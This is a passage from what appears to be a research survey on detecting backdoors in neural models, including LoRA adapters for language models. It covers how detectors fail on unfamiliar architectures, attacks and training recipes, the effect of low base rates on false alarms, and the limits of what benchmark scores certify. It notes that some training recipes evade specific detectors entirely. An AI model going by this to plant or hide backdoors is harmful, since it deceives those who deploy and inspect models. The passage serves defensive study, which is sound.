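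*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a similar idea on more than one model. A statistic based on the sizes of the weight changes perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold can fail even when the statistic separates clean from backdoored adapters. The statistic had an AUROC of 1 at ranks 8, 16 and 32, where rank is a setting that limits how complex an adapter's changes can be. But the threshold chosen at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

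Lelle's other detector adds various phrases to the start of prompts and checks whether the model's answers change. Its thresholds worked without adjustment on the larger model and on a model from another family. However, the larger model's test set had only four clean adapters, and the detector did worse when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

A difference in training recipe can cause false alarms too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a detector that looks for trigger words in a model's weight changes flagged two of six clean models because their recipe did not match that of the reference models. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. Khilar also fixed the method in writing before creating further triggers to test it on, so it could not have been tuned to those triggers. The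 detector then ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two architectures, although the models were small and the task was artificial.

### Holding out attacks, architectures and training procedures

A better test would keep whole groups of models out of the detector's development. Holding out an attack shows whether the detector works only on the triggers used to develop it. Holding out an architecture shows whether it depends on a particular network design. Holding out a training procedure shows whether it responds to how a model was trained rather than to the backdoor, provided that the held-out group includes clean models trained in the new way.

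*ArcGen* shows why detectors should be tested separately on new architectures and new attacks. Its experiments trained meta-classifiers on three architectures and tested them on those and three others. One of these meta-classifiers was Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), from Xu and colleagues' paper on meta neural analysis. For BadNets backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers, MNTD had an average AUROC of 0.91 on the familiar architectures and 0.53, close to guessing, on the unfamiliar ones. It did better against a new attack, scoring 0.98 and 0.93 on two familiar architectures for handwritten digits when the trigger was a striped pattern absent from its training examples. A single score for all these models would not show that architecture was the main weakness.

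The ArcGen detector, which tries to remove the effect of architecture from a model's outputs, scored 0.80 on the same unfamiliar architectures. On classifiers for ten ImageNet classes, its average AUROC across five unfamiliar architectures fell from 0.86 to 0.78 when its training models had learned ten other classes. Results from a single held-out architecture can also be misleading, since ArcGen's AUROC on EfficientNet-B0 ranged from 0.49 to 0.90 depending on which other architectures it had trained on.

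*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) partly tests whether scores carry over from one kind of model to another. Its image benchmark includes models trained in the ordinary way and models trained to resist adversarial examples (adversarial training). The paper's detector beat earlier ones by 11.4% on the ordinary models and 24.8% on the adversarially trained ones, so a comparison limited to ordinary training would have understated its advantage.

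Benchmarks should report the results for each group separately, because detectors with similar averages can have very different lowest scores. Across the three training intensities for hate speech, DBS averages 63% and Meta Classifier averages 61%, but their lowest scores are 43% and 0%, respectively.

### Ten backdoors among 10,000 models

Even if a detector's error rates stay the same outside the benchmark, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The expected numbers are

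$$0.95\times 10 = 9.5 \text{ backdoors caught}, \qquad 0.05\times 9{,}990 \approx 500 \text{ false alarms}.$$

The detector catches nine or ten of the backdoored models, but only about 2% of the models it flags have a backdoor:

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+499.5}\approx 1.9\%.$$

On a benchmark with 5,000 clean and 5,000 backdoored models, the same detector would catch 4,750 backdoors and raise 250 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. Its overall accuracy is 95% on both the benchmark and the site. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the site.

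For half the alarms on the site to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Showing that a detector's rate is this low requires testing it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had 2,000 clean networks in all. Meta Classifier flagged none of the 70 clean TrojAI models in the check by Yan and colleagues, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 4%, which would mean 400 false alarms on the site.

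A second detector could re-examine the 509 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave nine backdoored models and 25 clean ones flagged, few enough to investigate. But both detectors might wrongly flag the same clean models, such as those with strong natural shortcuts.

The figure of ten in 10,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common backdoored models are. If they are rarer than that, an even larger share of the alarms will be false.

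### What a narrow shared test can certify

A narrow benchmark can still expose weak methods. If a detector misses simple backdoors when every method gets the same models and data, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones. A small shared set of film-review classifiers would have been enough to reveal PICCOLO's 2% score. But a low score does not always mean that a method is bad. BEAT's results on EmbedX, for example, are not evidence against using it on large, safety-trained chat models. Developers should therefore state in advance which backdoors their detector is meant to find.

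A good score can show that a detector works well on the kinds of model in the test. For example, if a detector catches 95 of 100 backdoored models, its true detection rate for similar models is probably between 89% and 98%.

A benchmark score can't certify that a particular downloaded model is clean. In the example with 10,000 models, each model has a one in 1,000 chance of being backdoored before anyone scans it. If the detector catches 95% of the backdoors on the site, a model that passes has about a one in 19,000 chance of being backdoored. If the attackers used a recipe on which the detector catches nothing, as happened with Meta Classifier on the aggressively trained hate-speech models, the chance after a pass is about one in 950, slightly higher than before the scan. Someone downloading a model can't tell from the benchmark score which case applies.
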